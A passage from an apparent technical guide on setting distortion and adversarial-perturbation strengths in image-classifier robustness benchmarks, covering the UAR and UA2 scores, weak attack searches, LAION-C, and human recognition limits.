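| Fog | 85.8% (128) | 83.8% (256) | 79.0% (512) | 68.4% (2,048) | 67.9% (4,096) | 64.7% (8,192) |

Gabor noise matches the L∞ row well, with the six differences adding up to 13.5 points. For fog, the differences add up to 86.8 points, almost all from the last two levels. At level 6, fog is much easier for networks trained to resist fog than the L∞ attack is for networks trained to resist it.

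Kang and colleagues do not report which stopping condition applied to each type, but the accuracies suggest an answer. For L∞, accuracy fell from 84.6 to 12.9%, which met the 25% condition. For fog, it fell only from 85.8 to 64.7%, so the range probably ended because people could no longer recognise the pictures. The matching step supports this, because the sixth fog value had to be as close as possible to 12.9%. If the range had contained a size with an accuracy below 64.7%, the procedure would have chosen it. The range for snow, whose last value is 41.2%, probably ended for the same reason as fog.

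However, the published ranges do not follow the rule exactly. The rule as stated would have ended the Gabor range at 1,600, where accuracy had already fallen to 14.6%, but the range extends to 3,200.

### The Unforeseen Attack Robustness score

To summarise a model's results, Kang and colleagues compare its accuracies with the ATA values. For a perturbation type A and a model M, the Unforeseen Attack Robustness is

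$$\text{UAR}(A, M) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the model's accuracy under attack A at the size limit ε_k. A score of 100 means that the model did as well, on average, as networks trained against this very perturbation. Anyone with the table can compute the score from six attacks, without any adversarial training.

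The six ATA values average 60.5% for L∞ and 74.9% for fog. A model that averages 30% accuracy on both therefore scores about 50 against L∞ (30 ÷ 60.5) and about 40 against fog (30 ÷ 74.9). The fog score is lower because networks trained against fog are more accurate on it than networks trained against L∞ are on L∞. A score of 50 corresponds to an average accuracy of 30.2% against L∞ and 37.5% against fog, so readers need the accuracies themselves to know how often a model fails.

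The score also depends on the defences available in 2019. A better way of training against fog would raise the ATA values and so lower every existing model's fog score. To avoid this problem, Kang and colleagues recommend keeping their ResNet-50 values as a common standard, even for models with other architectures, but scores can then eventually exceed 100.

Kang and colleagues tested several perturbation types and found a drop in robustness that the L∞ test alone would have missed. When they raised the L∞ limit used in training from 4 to 16, the UAR against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average UAR over six other types (L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor) fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Training with L2 perturbations gave a better average of up to 50.7. Training against L∞ and L2 together raised this only to 50.9 and took twice as much computation.

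### Why an undefended model is a poor guide

An ordinary network also fails early. Its UAR against L∞ was 7.3, so its accuracies at the six limits add up to 7.3% of the total of the six ATA values (362.8), or about 26.5 points. If its accuracy never rises with the limit, it was at most 26.5% at a limit of 1 and at most about 13% at a limit of 2. A builder who applied the 25% rule to this network would stop no later than a limit of 2, where adversarially trained networks still score more than 80%. The test would then lack the larger limits, which separate strong defences from weak ones.

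Testing only a narrow range of distortion strengths can give misleading results, even for defended models. Kang and colleagues show a network trained against L2 perturbations that seems to resist small elastic distortions, which warp the picture, but whose accuracy collapses when the distortions are larger.

Relying on human recognition can also lead a builder to set the upper limit too high. OpenAI's summary *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) points out that an attack with a large limit makes full use of it only against a strong defence. A small change is enough to fool an undefended network, so the espresso maker in OpenAI's example remains clear. An attack with the same limit on a stronger model might produce an unrecognisable picture, so builders should judge recognisability from images computed against the most robust models in the test.

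Some tests use an undefended model to set the perturbation limit. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) searches for the limit at which an ordinary network's accuracy first drops below 1%, then compares adversarially trained networks at that limit. This ensures that any remaining accuracy is due to the defence, but it doesn't locate the perturbation size at which the defended networks fail.

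### Fixed sizes in the revised ImageNet-UA

The benchmark based on this work is called ImageNet-UA. For the 2023 revision, Kaufmann and colleagues dropped the six matched sizes and listed a low, a medium and a high limit for each of 19 attacks. The JPEG attack, which changes the image in its compressed form, has limits of 1/255, 3/255 and 6/255. An attack that overlays wood grain has limits of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an extensive search for the most effective step sizes, but they give no rule for the limits, such as a target error rate. In their check of the medium limits, human raters still recognised most of the images.

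The main score, UA2, is the average accuracy over eight of the attacks at the medium limit. Unlike UAR, it is not divided by a reference value, so it is easier to understand and stays the same when better defences appear. But the attacks differ in difficulty at the medium limit. The ResNet-50 trained against L2 perturbations, with a UA2 of 13.9%, scored 39.7% against JPEG and 0.3% against an attack that overlays coloured polygons. JPEG alone contributed more than a third of its score. A model's accuracy against the polygons could increase many times over and hardly change the average, so the eight separate accuracies should be reported with the score.

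The two versions of the paper use different limits, so anyone who cites one needs to also name the version. For fog, the earlier version has sizes from 128 to 8,192, and the revision has limits of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

### A flat curve can mean a weak search

An attack can miss errors within the perturbation limit, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that a stronger attack tightens this bound but usually takes more computing time.

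For pixel changes, we can calculate an upper bound on worst-case accuracy at large distortion limits. With an L∞ limit of 128 on the 0-to-255 scale, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey. The model then gives one answer for all of them, so with K equally frequent classes its worst-case accuracy is at most 1/K. At a limit of 255, the attacker can replace a photograph of a dog with one of a boat, and worst-case accuracy is zero for any model that ever gives two different answers. A measured curve that levels off at 40% and stays there up to 255 therefore overestimates worst-case accuracy at the largest limits. For this reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises testers to run an attack without any limit, since a success rate below 100% means they have applied the attack incorrectly.

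Kaufmann and colleagues report a clear case. They attacked DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained on a large collection of images, with ordinary PGD and then with two stronger programs from AutoAttack. For comparison they attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the same way. These are the accuracies on ImageNet:

| L∞ limit | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, stronger attacks | DINOv2, PGD | DINOv2, stronger attacks |
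|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.8% | 43.6% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 38.9% | 33.8% | 15.3% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 23.9% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

Under PGD, the ResNet-50's accuracy halves as the perturbation limit rises from 2 to 8, while DINOv2's barely changes. Stronger attacks lower the ResNet-50's accuracy by only a few more points but reduce DINOv2's to zero even at the smallest limit, which suggests that DINOv2's curve was flat under PGD because PGD was missing errors.

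A weak search can also make the stopping rule take effect too late. On ImageNet-100, DINOv2 scored 42.3, 39.7 and 37.7% under PGD at the same three limits. A builder who doubled the limit until accuracy fell below 25% would have continued past 8, although the stronger attacks had already reduced accuracy to 0% at 2. DINOv2 also has the highest UA2 in the revised paper's main results, 27.7%. That score may also be too high because all eight attacks used to calculate it rely on PGD, but Kaufmann and colleagues did not repeat them with a stronger search.

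The fog curve from 2019 is harder to interpret. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points while the size limit rose fourfold, from 2,048 to 8,192. The networks may have learned to classify images correctly despite this kind of fog, since they were trained on it, or the search may have missed the worst fog patterns. The argument about grey images and boats doesn't settle the question, because it assumes the attacker can change every pixel freely.

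An obvious check is to give the search more computing time. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends also plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack, such as its number of steps, at a fixed perturbation limit. If accuracy is still falling at the last point, the search has not finished. Kang and colleagues found only minor differences between 50 and 200 steps. A flat curve is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search with uninformative gradients can run for any number of steps without getting closer to an error. The tester should therefore also try another attack program and perturbations computed on other models. If either reveals an error within the limit that the original search missed, the original result overstated the classifier's robustness.

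### Stored and recomputed perturbations

A builder can compute the perturbations once on a source model and publish the images. Others can then run the same test on every later model without gradients or much computing power. But the perturbations exploit weaknesses of the source model that other models may not share. Another model's accuracy on the stored images is therefore at best a loose upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

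Kaufmann and colleagues measured the difference on 1,000 images. In this table, "stored" perturbations were computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, and "recomputed" ones on the model in that row.

| Model | Clean | Stored, L∞ | Recomputed, L∞ | Stored, average of 8 attacks | Recomputed, average of 8 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | 75.2% | 0% | 0% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| ViT-small | 78.5% | 73.1% | 0% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
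| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1% | 74.8% | 0% | 67.7% | 12.2% |
| Swin-small, adversarially trained | 71.1% | 70.6% | 53.8% | 50.4% | 21.4% |

The stored images give the wrong order. On them, the adversarially trained Swin has the lowest accuracy of the three models that were not the source. With perturbations recomputed for each model, it has the highest, and the other two fall to zero under the L∞ attack. The stored L∞ images mostly reflect clean accuracy. Stored perturbations do still have some adversarial effect, since random perturbations of the same eight types left ViT-small at 69.2% instead of 60.0%. (The ResNet-50's 13.2% differs from the 1.6% in the main results, so the settings were probably different, and these figures are best compared only with each other.)

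A stored set suits regression tests, which check whether a new version of a model still handles the same difficult images. It also represents an attacker who can't see the model and must prepare the attack on another. A claim about worst-case accuracy requires recomputing the perturbations for the model being tested. To allow this, the builder should publish the attack program, the distortion limit, the number and size of steps, and the random seed. The seed may matter little, since the UA2 of two ResNet-50 models had standard deviations of only 0.1 and 0.04 points over five seeds.

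A lossless file format matters even more for stored perturbations than for corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that a network can be very sensitive to compression. An Inception network trained on noisy images scored 57% on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C when they added the noise in memory, but 10% on the published JPEG files. An adversarial perturbation may depend on equally small pixel differences, and compression could weaken it or add damage of its own.

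### Errors in noise and the nearest error

Random noise gives some information about the nearest error without any search. Ford and colleagues start from a picture x₀ and a flat boundary at distance d, beyond which every answer is wrong. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and it also has a standard deviation of σ. A noisy copy is misclassified if that part is larger than d, which happens with probability

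$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula.

With σ at 0.1 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the formula gives these distances, including the 0.23 from the example at the start:

| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the nearest error |
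|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

Going from 1% to one in a million makes errors ten thousand times rarer but only doubles the distance.

The formula applies to the error rate over noisy copies of a single picture, not to a test set's overall error rate. If one picture in a hundred is always misclassified and the others never are, the overall error rate is 1%, but the distances from the other 99 to the boundary can't be calculated from it. With 1,000 noisy copies of one picture and an error rate of about 1%, the estimated distance has a standard error of roughly 5%, provided that the boundary is flat.

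The formula also fails when the target error rate is high. For an image 0.23 from a flat boundary, it gives an error rate of 12% at a σ of 0.2 and 28% at 0.4. This rate approaches 50% as the noise increases but never reaches it, whereas real classifiers with many classes often exceed 50%. The builder therefore has to measure the error at a noise level where mistakes are still rare.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the flat-boundary prediction holds. For each test picture, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most pictures came close to the prediction, but individual pictures can deviate widely. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies (σ = 0.08) as "miniature poodle", which would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246 if the boundary were flat.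 A search aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, and a search for any wrong answer found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. These searches give only upper estimates, so closer errors may exist.

A related result requires no assumption about the boundary. If a share μ of the noisy copies is misclassified, with μ below 50%, then at least half of all the noisy copies are within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how much of a normal distribution can lie far from a given set. The result doesn't guarantee that the clean picture is also this close to an error.

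Because accuracy in Gaussian noise is linked to the distance to the nearest error, it can also help reveal when the search for errors was too weak. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had seemed to work only because they denied the attacker useful gradients. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. If a defence is reported to greatly increase the distance to the nearest error but does not improve accuracy in noise, it should be tested with a stronger attack.

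A claim can be true even if the model fails this check. An adversarially trained model for handwritten digits resisted small L∞ perturbations but scored 78.2% in strong Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. Its decision boundary was far from flat, probably because it had learned to turn grey pixels black or white. A model that passes the check may still be vulnerable to other corruptions. Adversarial training improved a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy in noise but lowered its accuracy on the strongest contrast corruption from 85.7% to 55.3%.

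## How far human recognition sets the upper limit

Every distorted image in a stress-test set keeps the label of the clean photograph it was made from. The builder assumes that this label still holds, but at some distortion strength it no longer does. If noise has turned a photograph of a dog into a uniform grey, no classifier can find the dog, and a wrong answer no longer indicates a flaw in the model.

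A label can also become inaccurate when other objects fill most of the picture. One distortion in LAION-C, the test set by Li and colleagues, pastes small patches of other photographs over the image. At the highest level, the patches hide about 92% of the object. A model that names something shown in the patches may then describe the picture better than the official label.

The builder can't tell from a target error rate whether a picture is difficult or meaningless, because the reference model's error rises in both cases. The builder therefore needs a second limit, and human recognition is the obvious source. Kang and colleagues, for example, stopped increasing the perturbation size early if the images confused people. But a picture that people can't recognise may still contain enough information to identify the object.

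### What people miss and what is gone

The information left in the images at strength s sets a ceiling on accuracy:

$$B(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_{y} P(y \mid x')\Big]$$

Here x' is a distorted image, and P(y | x') is the probability that the original belonged to class y, given the distorted image. B is the highest accuracy any classifier could achieve on the distorted images. It is 100% if every distorted image still determines its class, and falls to chance level if nothing useful remains. Suppose B is 60% and a model scores 40%. The model is wrong on 60% of the images, but the best possible classifier would still be wrong on 40%, so a better model could reduce the error by at most 20 percentage points.

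Nobody can calculate B for real photographs, but the accuracy of any observer, human or machine, is a lower bound on it, apart from sampling error. If people score at chance and a program scores 45%, B is at least 45%. If both score at chance, the information may be gone, or it may still be there for a better program to find.

Programs can succeed where people fail because they can add up very weak evidence. Suppose that two known patterns differ by δ = 0.02 in each of n = 10,000 pixels, and that the builder adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.38, the strongest in ImageNet-C. In any one pixel, the noise is 19 times as large as the difference. A program that combines all the pixels still tells the patterns apart with probability

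$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}\right) = \Phi(2.63) = 99.6\%$$

if one ignores the clipping of extreme pixel values. A person would probably see only noise. Real dogs don't all match one known pattern, so the advantage is smaller for photographs.

Programs also read exact pixel values. A photograph darkened to 2% of its brightness looks black on a screen, but it still has six grey levels, from 0 to 5, which a program can stretch back over the full range.

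The background can also hint at the label. For example, water around a hidden object makes "boat" a good guess. B includes this information even though the boat is no longer visible, so a high B shows that the label can be recovered, but not that the image still tests object recognition.

### Distortions that web-trained models have not met

Li and colleagues built LAION-C because they believe ImageNet-C's distortions are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on pictures from the web. They searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of such pictures, and easily found examples resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. Current models had levelled off at similar scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C varied widely. The researchers also calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two image collections differ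 in a neural network's features, and got about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

The search is the most direct evidence of prior exposure, but it shows only that the collection contains such pictures, not how many a model saw in training. The other two results can't separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, because stronger noise would also lower accuracy and probably increase the distance. Prior exposure is therefore likely, but these results don't show how much of a model's ImageNet-C score it explains. The two sets still rank models similarly. Across 40 models, Kendall's rank correlation was 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs come in the same order on both.

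The six distortions are deliberately artificial:

| Distortion | What it does | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces tiles with pictures of similar colour | tile setting 4 | tile setting 28 |
| Glitched | shifts regions sideways and offsets the colours | 4 regions, by 8% of the width | 20 regions, by 200% of the width |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture in short coloured strokes | 224 columns | 60 columns |
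| Geometric shapes | covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | pastes on patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate cells | ±50 | ±150 to 255 |

(Li and colleagues describe the mosaic setting both as the number of tiles per side and as the tile size. Only the tile size makes sense, since larger tiles lose more detail.)

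The set has 4,368 photographs, 273 in each of 16 broad classes such as "bird" and "chair". Applying six distortions at five levels each produces 131,040 images. Li and colleagues removed by hand any photograph that also showed an object from another of the 16 classes. This prevents one common kind of wrong label before any distortion is applied. The levels are meant to run from near-perfect accuracy to chance for either people or the reference model, a ViT-B, so the top level doesn't mark the human limit for every distortion.

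### How people and models did on LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 19 students in a darkened cabin, after excluding a twentieth who reported extreme tiredness. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. After two practice blocks with other distortions, each student classified 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. Students earned a small bonus for accurate blocks.

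The published breakdown covers 16 of the 58 vision models. This table compares people with a ResNet-50 and with the best of the 16 in each row, in per cent:

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | ResNet-50 | Best listed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 28.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 20.8 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 18.8 | 58.2 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 21.2 | 81.0 |
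| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 7.0 | 53.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 23.4 | 98.6 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 19.9 | 67.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or exceed the best human observers. The best models lead by a very large margin on shapes, stickers and the checkerboard. People and the best models are close on the other three distortions, and people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, averaged 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the images.

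The "best person" varies between entries. Each student saw only two distortions, so each entry is the highest score among about six students, with 300 pictures each. Even if all six were equally good, the highest score would be about 4 points above the average by luck. This makes the human benchmark slightly too high, so it doesn't weaken the finding in favour of the models.

People and models also fail on different pictures. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

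$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. The values were at most about 0.45, and 1 would mean identical errors. Suppose a person scores 50%, a model scores 60%, and κ is 0.4. They then agree on 70% of the pictures, and on the other 30% exactly one of them is right. Apart from lucky guesses, those pictures still contained enough information for somebody.

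To find out how much information remained, Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions. These are its accuracies at level 5:

| Distortion | Before this training | After this training |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Glitched | 47.1% | 93.4% |
| Vertical lines | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 56.6% | 92.5% |
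| Geometric shapes | – | 73.7% |
| Stickers | – | 14.3% |

(The table omits two earlier accuracies because the published values for single levels don't match the published averages.)

For vertical lines, B is at least 90% at level 5, so most of the untrained model's errors there were avoidable. For stickers, the trained model reached only 14.3% accuracy, where chance is 6.25%. The stickers probably leave little usable information, although Li and colleagues think more careful training might recover more. They call the trained model's accuracy an upper bound for ordinary models, but it is a lower bound on the information in the images.

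Li and colleagues suspect that the trained model uses cues that people don't. They also suggest that ordinary models succeed on stickers partly because bits of the background remain visible. If so, a high score on that distortion partly measures how well a model guesses an object from its surroundings.

### Strength as lost visual information

LAION-C's levels have no common unit, since nobody can say whether 600 shapes are a stronger distortion than 400 stickers. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, used one scale for 14 corruptions:

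$$\Delta_v = \max\big(0,\; 1-\text{VIF}(x,x')\big)$$

Visual information fidelity (VIF) uses a simple statistical model of human vision to estimate how much information a viewer could extract from the distorted image x', as a share of what the same viewer could extract from the original x. A Δᵥ of 0 means no loss of quality, and 1 means that all the visual information is gone. VIF suits changes that weaken the local signal or add noise to it, such as blur, noise, frost and brightness. It doesn't suit geometric changes, so it could not provide a scale for LAION-C's sideways shifts.

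For each corruption, Shen and colleagues drew settings at random, generated 50,000 images and sorted them into 40 intervals by Δᵥ, the amount of information lost. They calculated a model's accuracy in each interval and fitted a smooth curve that never rises as Δᵥ increases. The area under this curve is the model's average accuracy, with every amount of lost information weighted equally.

ImageNet-C covers much less of the range. For the nine corruptions that the two sets share, its images fill between 33% (motion blur and glass blur) and 59% (brightness) of the 40 intervals. Its Gaussian noise has almost no images below a Δᵥ of 0.5. Such gaps can change how models rank. One ResNet-50 beat another on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but lost to it over the full range.

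The human results come from 7,718 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise to interrupt further processing. People then chose one of 16 classes. Shen and colleagues collected about 70,000 answers on distorted images and 50,000 on clean ones, using only people who passed qualification and attention checks.

Two scores compare the human curve s_h with the model's curve s_m. A_h and A_m are the areas under the curves. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) subtracts the stretches where people are ahead:

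$$\text{HMRI} = 1-\frac{1}{A_h}\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\,s_h(v)-s_m(v)\big)\,dv$$

The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) measures the stretches where the model is ahead:

$$\text{MRSI} = \frac{1}{A_m}\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\,s_m(v)-s_h(v)\big)\,dv$$

Suppose people score 90% up to a Δᵥ of 0.8 and 40% beyond it, while a model scores 80% and 50% over the same ranges. The areas under the accuracy curves are 0.80 for people and 0.74 for the model. People lead by 10 points over the first four fifths of the range, so HMRI is 1 − 0.08/0.80 = 0.90. The model leads by 10 points over the last fifth, so MRSI is 0.02/0.74, or about 0.027. To reach an HMRI of 1, the model must match people at every strength.

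None of the 21 models reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy in Gaussian noise. The three best came close, but they overtook people only when Δᵥ exceeded about 0.85, where human accuracy was falling quickly. The gap between models and people was largest for blur. For glass blur, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an area of 0.47 and an HMRI of 0.57, which imply a human area of about 0.82. Training on about 12,000 distorted images raised the network's area to 0.65 and its HMRI to 0.77, so many of its earlier errors were avoidable, as with LAION-C's vertical lines.

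Shen and colleagues also scored consistency, the share of images that get the same answer before and after distortion. On this measure, three models reached an HMRI of 1 under Gaussian noise. The comparison favours models at low strengths, because a fixed program always gives the same answer to the same picture, while a person who sees it for a fifth of a second may not.

### Why the two comparisons differ

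Shen and colleagues concluded that the gap between people and models is larger than earlier tests suggested. A year later, Li and colleagues concluded from LAION-C that the best models had closed it. Testing conditions can't explain the disagreement, because they should have helped the people in LAION-C. Those participants were students who saw each image for 2.5 seconds in a laboratory, with practice and bonuses, while Shen's participants worked online and saw each image for only 0.2 seconds.

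The distortions are a more likely explanation. Shen and colleagues used mostly blur and noise, and human accuracy held up until most of the measured information was gone. Half of LAION-C's distortions cover the object or scramble its brightness, which greatly lowers human accuracy. People and the best models have similar accuracy on LAION-C's mosaic, glitched and vertical-line images, which break up outlines and textures instead.

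The studies also tested different models. Many of the 21 models in the 2024 study were versions of ResNet-50, and one was AlexNet, from 2012. The strongest results on LAION-C come from large transformers, several of them trained on web images. The older networks tested on LAION-C do far worse than people, which agrees with what Shen and colleagues found.

Part of the disagreement comes from how each study defines success. Shen and colleagues require a model to match the average person at every strength, whereas Li and colleagues mostly compare the best model with the best person. Under Shen and colleagues' stricter rule, no model would fully match people on LAION-C's vertical lines either, because people do better at the highest level. To separate these explanations, someone would have to test the same people, under the same conditions, and the same models on both sets of distortions. Until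 then, a builder shouldn't assume that a human limit measured on one kind of distortion applies to another.

### Requirements based on human tolerance

A builder may want to know the distortion strength at which people begin to make more errors, rather than the strength at which they fail completely. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses this point to define a requirement for safety-critical vision software. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the software's either. One version of the requirement covers whether the software's answers are correct, and another covers whether they stay the same, which can be checked without labels.

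About 2,000 people judged whether pictures contained a car, again after a 200-millisecond view. Hu and colleagues used eight corruptions, 1,000 pairs of clean and distorted pictures for each, and five people per picture. They sorted the pairs by Δᵥ and used a one-sided binomial test to find where human accuracy fell significantly below its value on clean pictures. These are the resulting limits for correct answers:

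| Corruption | ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Shift of colour channels | 0.82 | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | – |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's running text gives 0.80.)

The limits on Δᵥ range from 0.48 to 0.98 across distortions. They would be about the same if Δᵥ directly measured difficulty for people, so each distortion needs its own human test. The limits also depend on the task. Saying whether a blurred picture contains a car is easier than choosing among 16 classes, so these limits are probably too high for a 16-class test.

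The limit also depends on the number of answers. Suppose people are right on 95% of clean pictures. With 50 answers in an interval, the drop becomes significant when accuracy reaches 88%, but with 500 answers it becomes significant at 93%. A small study therefore allows stronger distortion. Five people judging the same picture don't provide five independent answers, just as copies of one photograph don't count as separate photographs.

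Hu and colleagues' test for the software is strict in the opposite direction. In their example, a ResNet-50 lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy within the tolerated range of Gaussian noise, with a standard error of 0.61 points. The model failed because the upper confidence bound on the loss, 1.45 points, was above zero. This doesn't show that noise harmed the model, since a model with no loss would fail about 95% of the time. A practical requirement should therefore state the largest acceptable loss, such as 2 points.

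### A procedure for the human check

The builder picks photographs at random, including dark and bright ones, from every class of the calibration images and distorts them at the levels being tested. No person should see the same photograph twice, even at different levels, because someone who has seen a mild version can use it to recognize a stronger one. Hu et al. and Shen et al. both followed this rule. Some people should see the undistorted photographs, so that the builder can tell which were already ambiguous. Practice pictures should use other distortions, as in LAION-C, so that people don't learn the ones under test.

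How long people should see each picture depends on the purpose of the test. Showing it for 200 milliseconds suits a comparison between a model and a quick human glance. To find out whether a label still holds, the builder should let people look for as long as they want, since those who labelled the clean photographs also had time to look. Li and colleagues chose 2.5 seconds as a compromise between giving people time to consider the picture and keeping the experiment short.

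People should choose their answer from a fixed list of classes. Asking "Is this a dog?" would reveal the label, and if people typed their answers, the builder would have to decide whether "puppy" counts. If there are a thousand classes, the builder can combine them into broad groups, as Li and colleagues did. A forced choice also shows what people can recognise without being confident, and the builder can then ask whether they were guessing.

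One answer per picture, as in LAION-C, is enough to estimate human accuracy at a given distortion level, and the builder can put the saved effort into more photographs. Deciding whether an individual picture is recognisable takes answers from several people. If at least three of five people must be right, an unrecognisable picture passes by guessing alone 0.2% of the time with 16 classes, 0.9% with ten and 50% with two. A picture that each person has an 80% chance of recognising passes 94% of the time, but one with a 40% chance still passes 32% of the time, so borderline decisions are unreliable.

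These figures assume that people guess independently. If most viewers call every grey smear a "ball", pictures of balls will pass even when they are too distorted to recognize. The builder should therefore check the results for each class and how often people choose each answer. If four of five people choose the same wrong class for a distorted picture but the right one for the clean version, the distortion has probably changed what the picture shows.

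A level needs its own rule, fixed before the answers come in. A reasonable one requires human accuracy h to stay at least halfway between chance and the accuracy h₀ on clean pictures, with an allowance for sampling error:

$$h - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}} \;\ge\; \frac{h_0 + 1/K}{2}$$

With ten classes and a clean accuracy of 96%, the limit is 53% human accuracy, halfway between chance (10%) and clean accuracy. If 200 people each judge a different photograph, at least 118 must be right, to allow for sampling error. The halfway point is a convention, and a builder who wants nearly every label to hold should choose a higher limit.

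Removing single pictures has a side effect that removing a whole level doesn't. If the builder drops unrecognisable pictures separately at each level, those left at level 5 will mostly show large, clear objects, and a model's accuracy may rise from level 4 to level 5 for that reason alone. The builder can drop a photograph from all levels as soon as it fails at one, or keep every picture and publish the human answers beside it. (An automatic filter for pictures that have lost their class is cheaper, but it replaces human judgement with that of another model.)

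A full check of ten distortions at five levels, with 200 photographs per level and five people per photograph, requires 50,000 answers, or about 69 hours at five seconds per answer. Testing only the upper levels saves much of this time. Shen and colleagues found that human accuracy curves were statistically indistinguishable among four kinds of noise, and among five kinds of blur. One human test may therefore be enough for each group, if the builder matches the images by Δᵥ rather than by level number.

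### Keeping or removing the extreme levels

Including distortion levels beyond human recognition leaves room to measure improvement in better models. Li and colleagues' training experiment shows that much of that improvement is achievable. A model's accuracy on the strongest checkerboard images rose from 56.6% to 92.5%, which they would have missed if they had removed those images because people find them hard. Extreme levels also help to locate the point where a model's accuracy collapses. If a model still scores 60% at the last level, its accuracy curve doesn't show where it fails.

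Images distorted beyond human recognition can also expose unwanted shortcuts. A model that names the right class when almost the whole object is hidden is probably using the background, which is a reason to examine the result separately rather than count it as better object recognition.

The case for removing unrecognizable images is strongest when a test depends on the object still being there. *SwordBench*, for example, uses ImageNet-C's corruptions to evaluate methods that try to cancel a corruption's effect inside a model, and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns. If the corruption has destroyed the object, no such method can restore the accuracy, so the method would score poorly because of the image.

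Including distortion levels at which people can't recognise the object also makes average accuracy harder to interpret. Suppose two models score 80% and 70% at each of three recognisable levels, and both score 10% at two unrecognisable ones. Their averages are 52% and 46%, so a difference of 10 points shrinks to 6. If the weaker model can guess the object from the background at the two unrecognisable levels, its average may exceed the better model's.

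The builder can avoid most of this by keeping the extreme images but reporting their results in a separate curve, so that the main average covers only the levels that passed the human check. Where human accuracy is near chance, the builder can train a model on the distortion, as Li and colleagues did. If that model does well, the level tests an ability that people lack. If it also stays near chance, the level has no proven use as a test of recognition, and the builder should drop it.

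The cutoff level should differ between distortions. Almost no defocus blur images in ImageNet-C have a Δᵥ above 0.8, while people in Hu and colleagues' experiment could still recognise cars at values up to 0.98. Their task was easier than choosing among 16 classes, but the gap suggests that many level 5 blur images are valid. Removing level 5 from every corruption would discard these along with the unrecognisable images.

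## How selecting images by model failure shapes the set

A builder can store each photograph at its failure point, the lowest tested distortion strength at which a reference model misclassifies it, instead of choosing one strength for the whole set. But which photographs enter the set, and how strongly each is distorted, then depend on that model's mistakes, and this changes what other models' scores on the set mean.

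### Failure points and the accuracy curve

Suppose the invented ten-class model from the start never recovers, so that a photograph it gets wrong at one level stays wrong at all stronger ones. Its 1,000 photographs then have these failure points:

| Failure point | Photographs | Running total | Error at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 200 | 200 | 20% |
| Level 1 | 60 | 260 | 26% |
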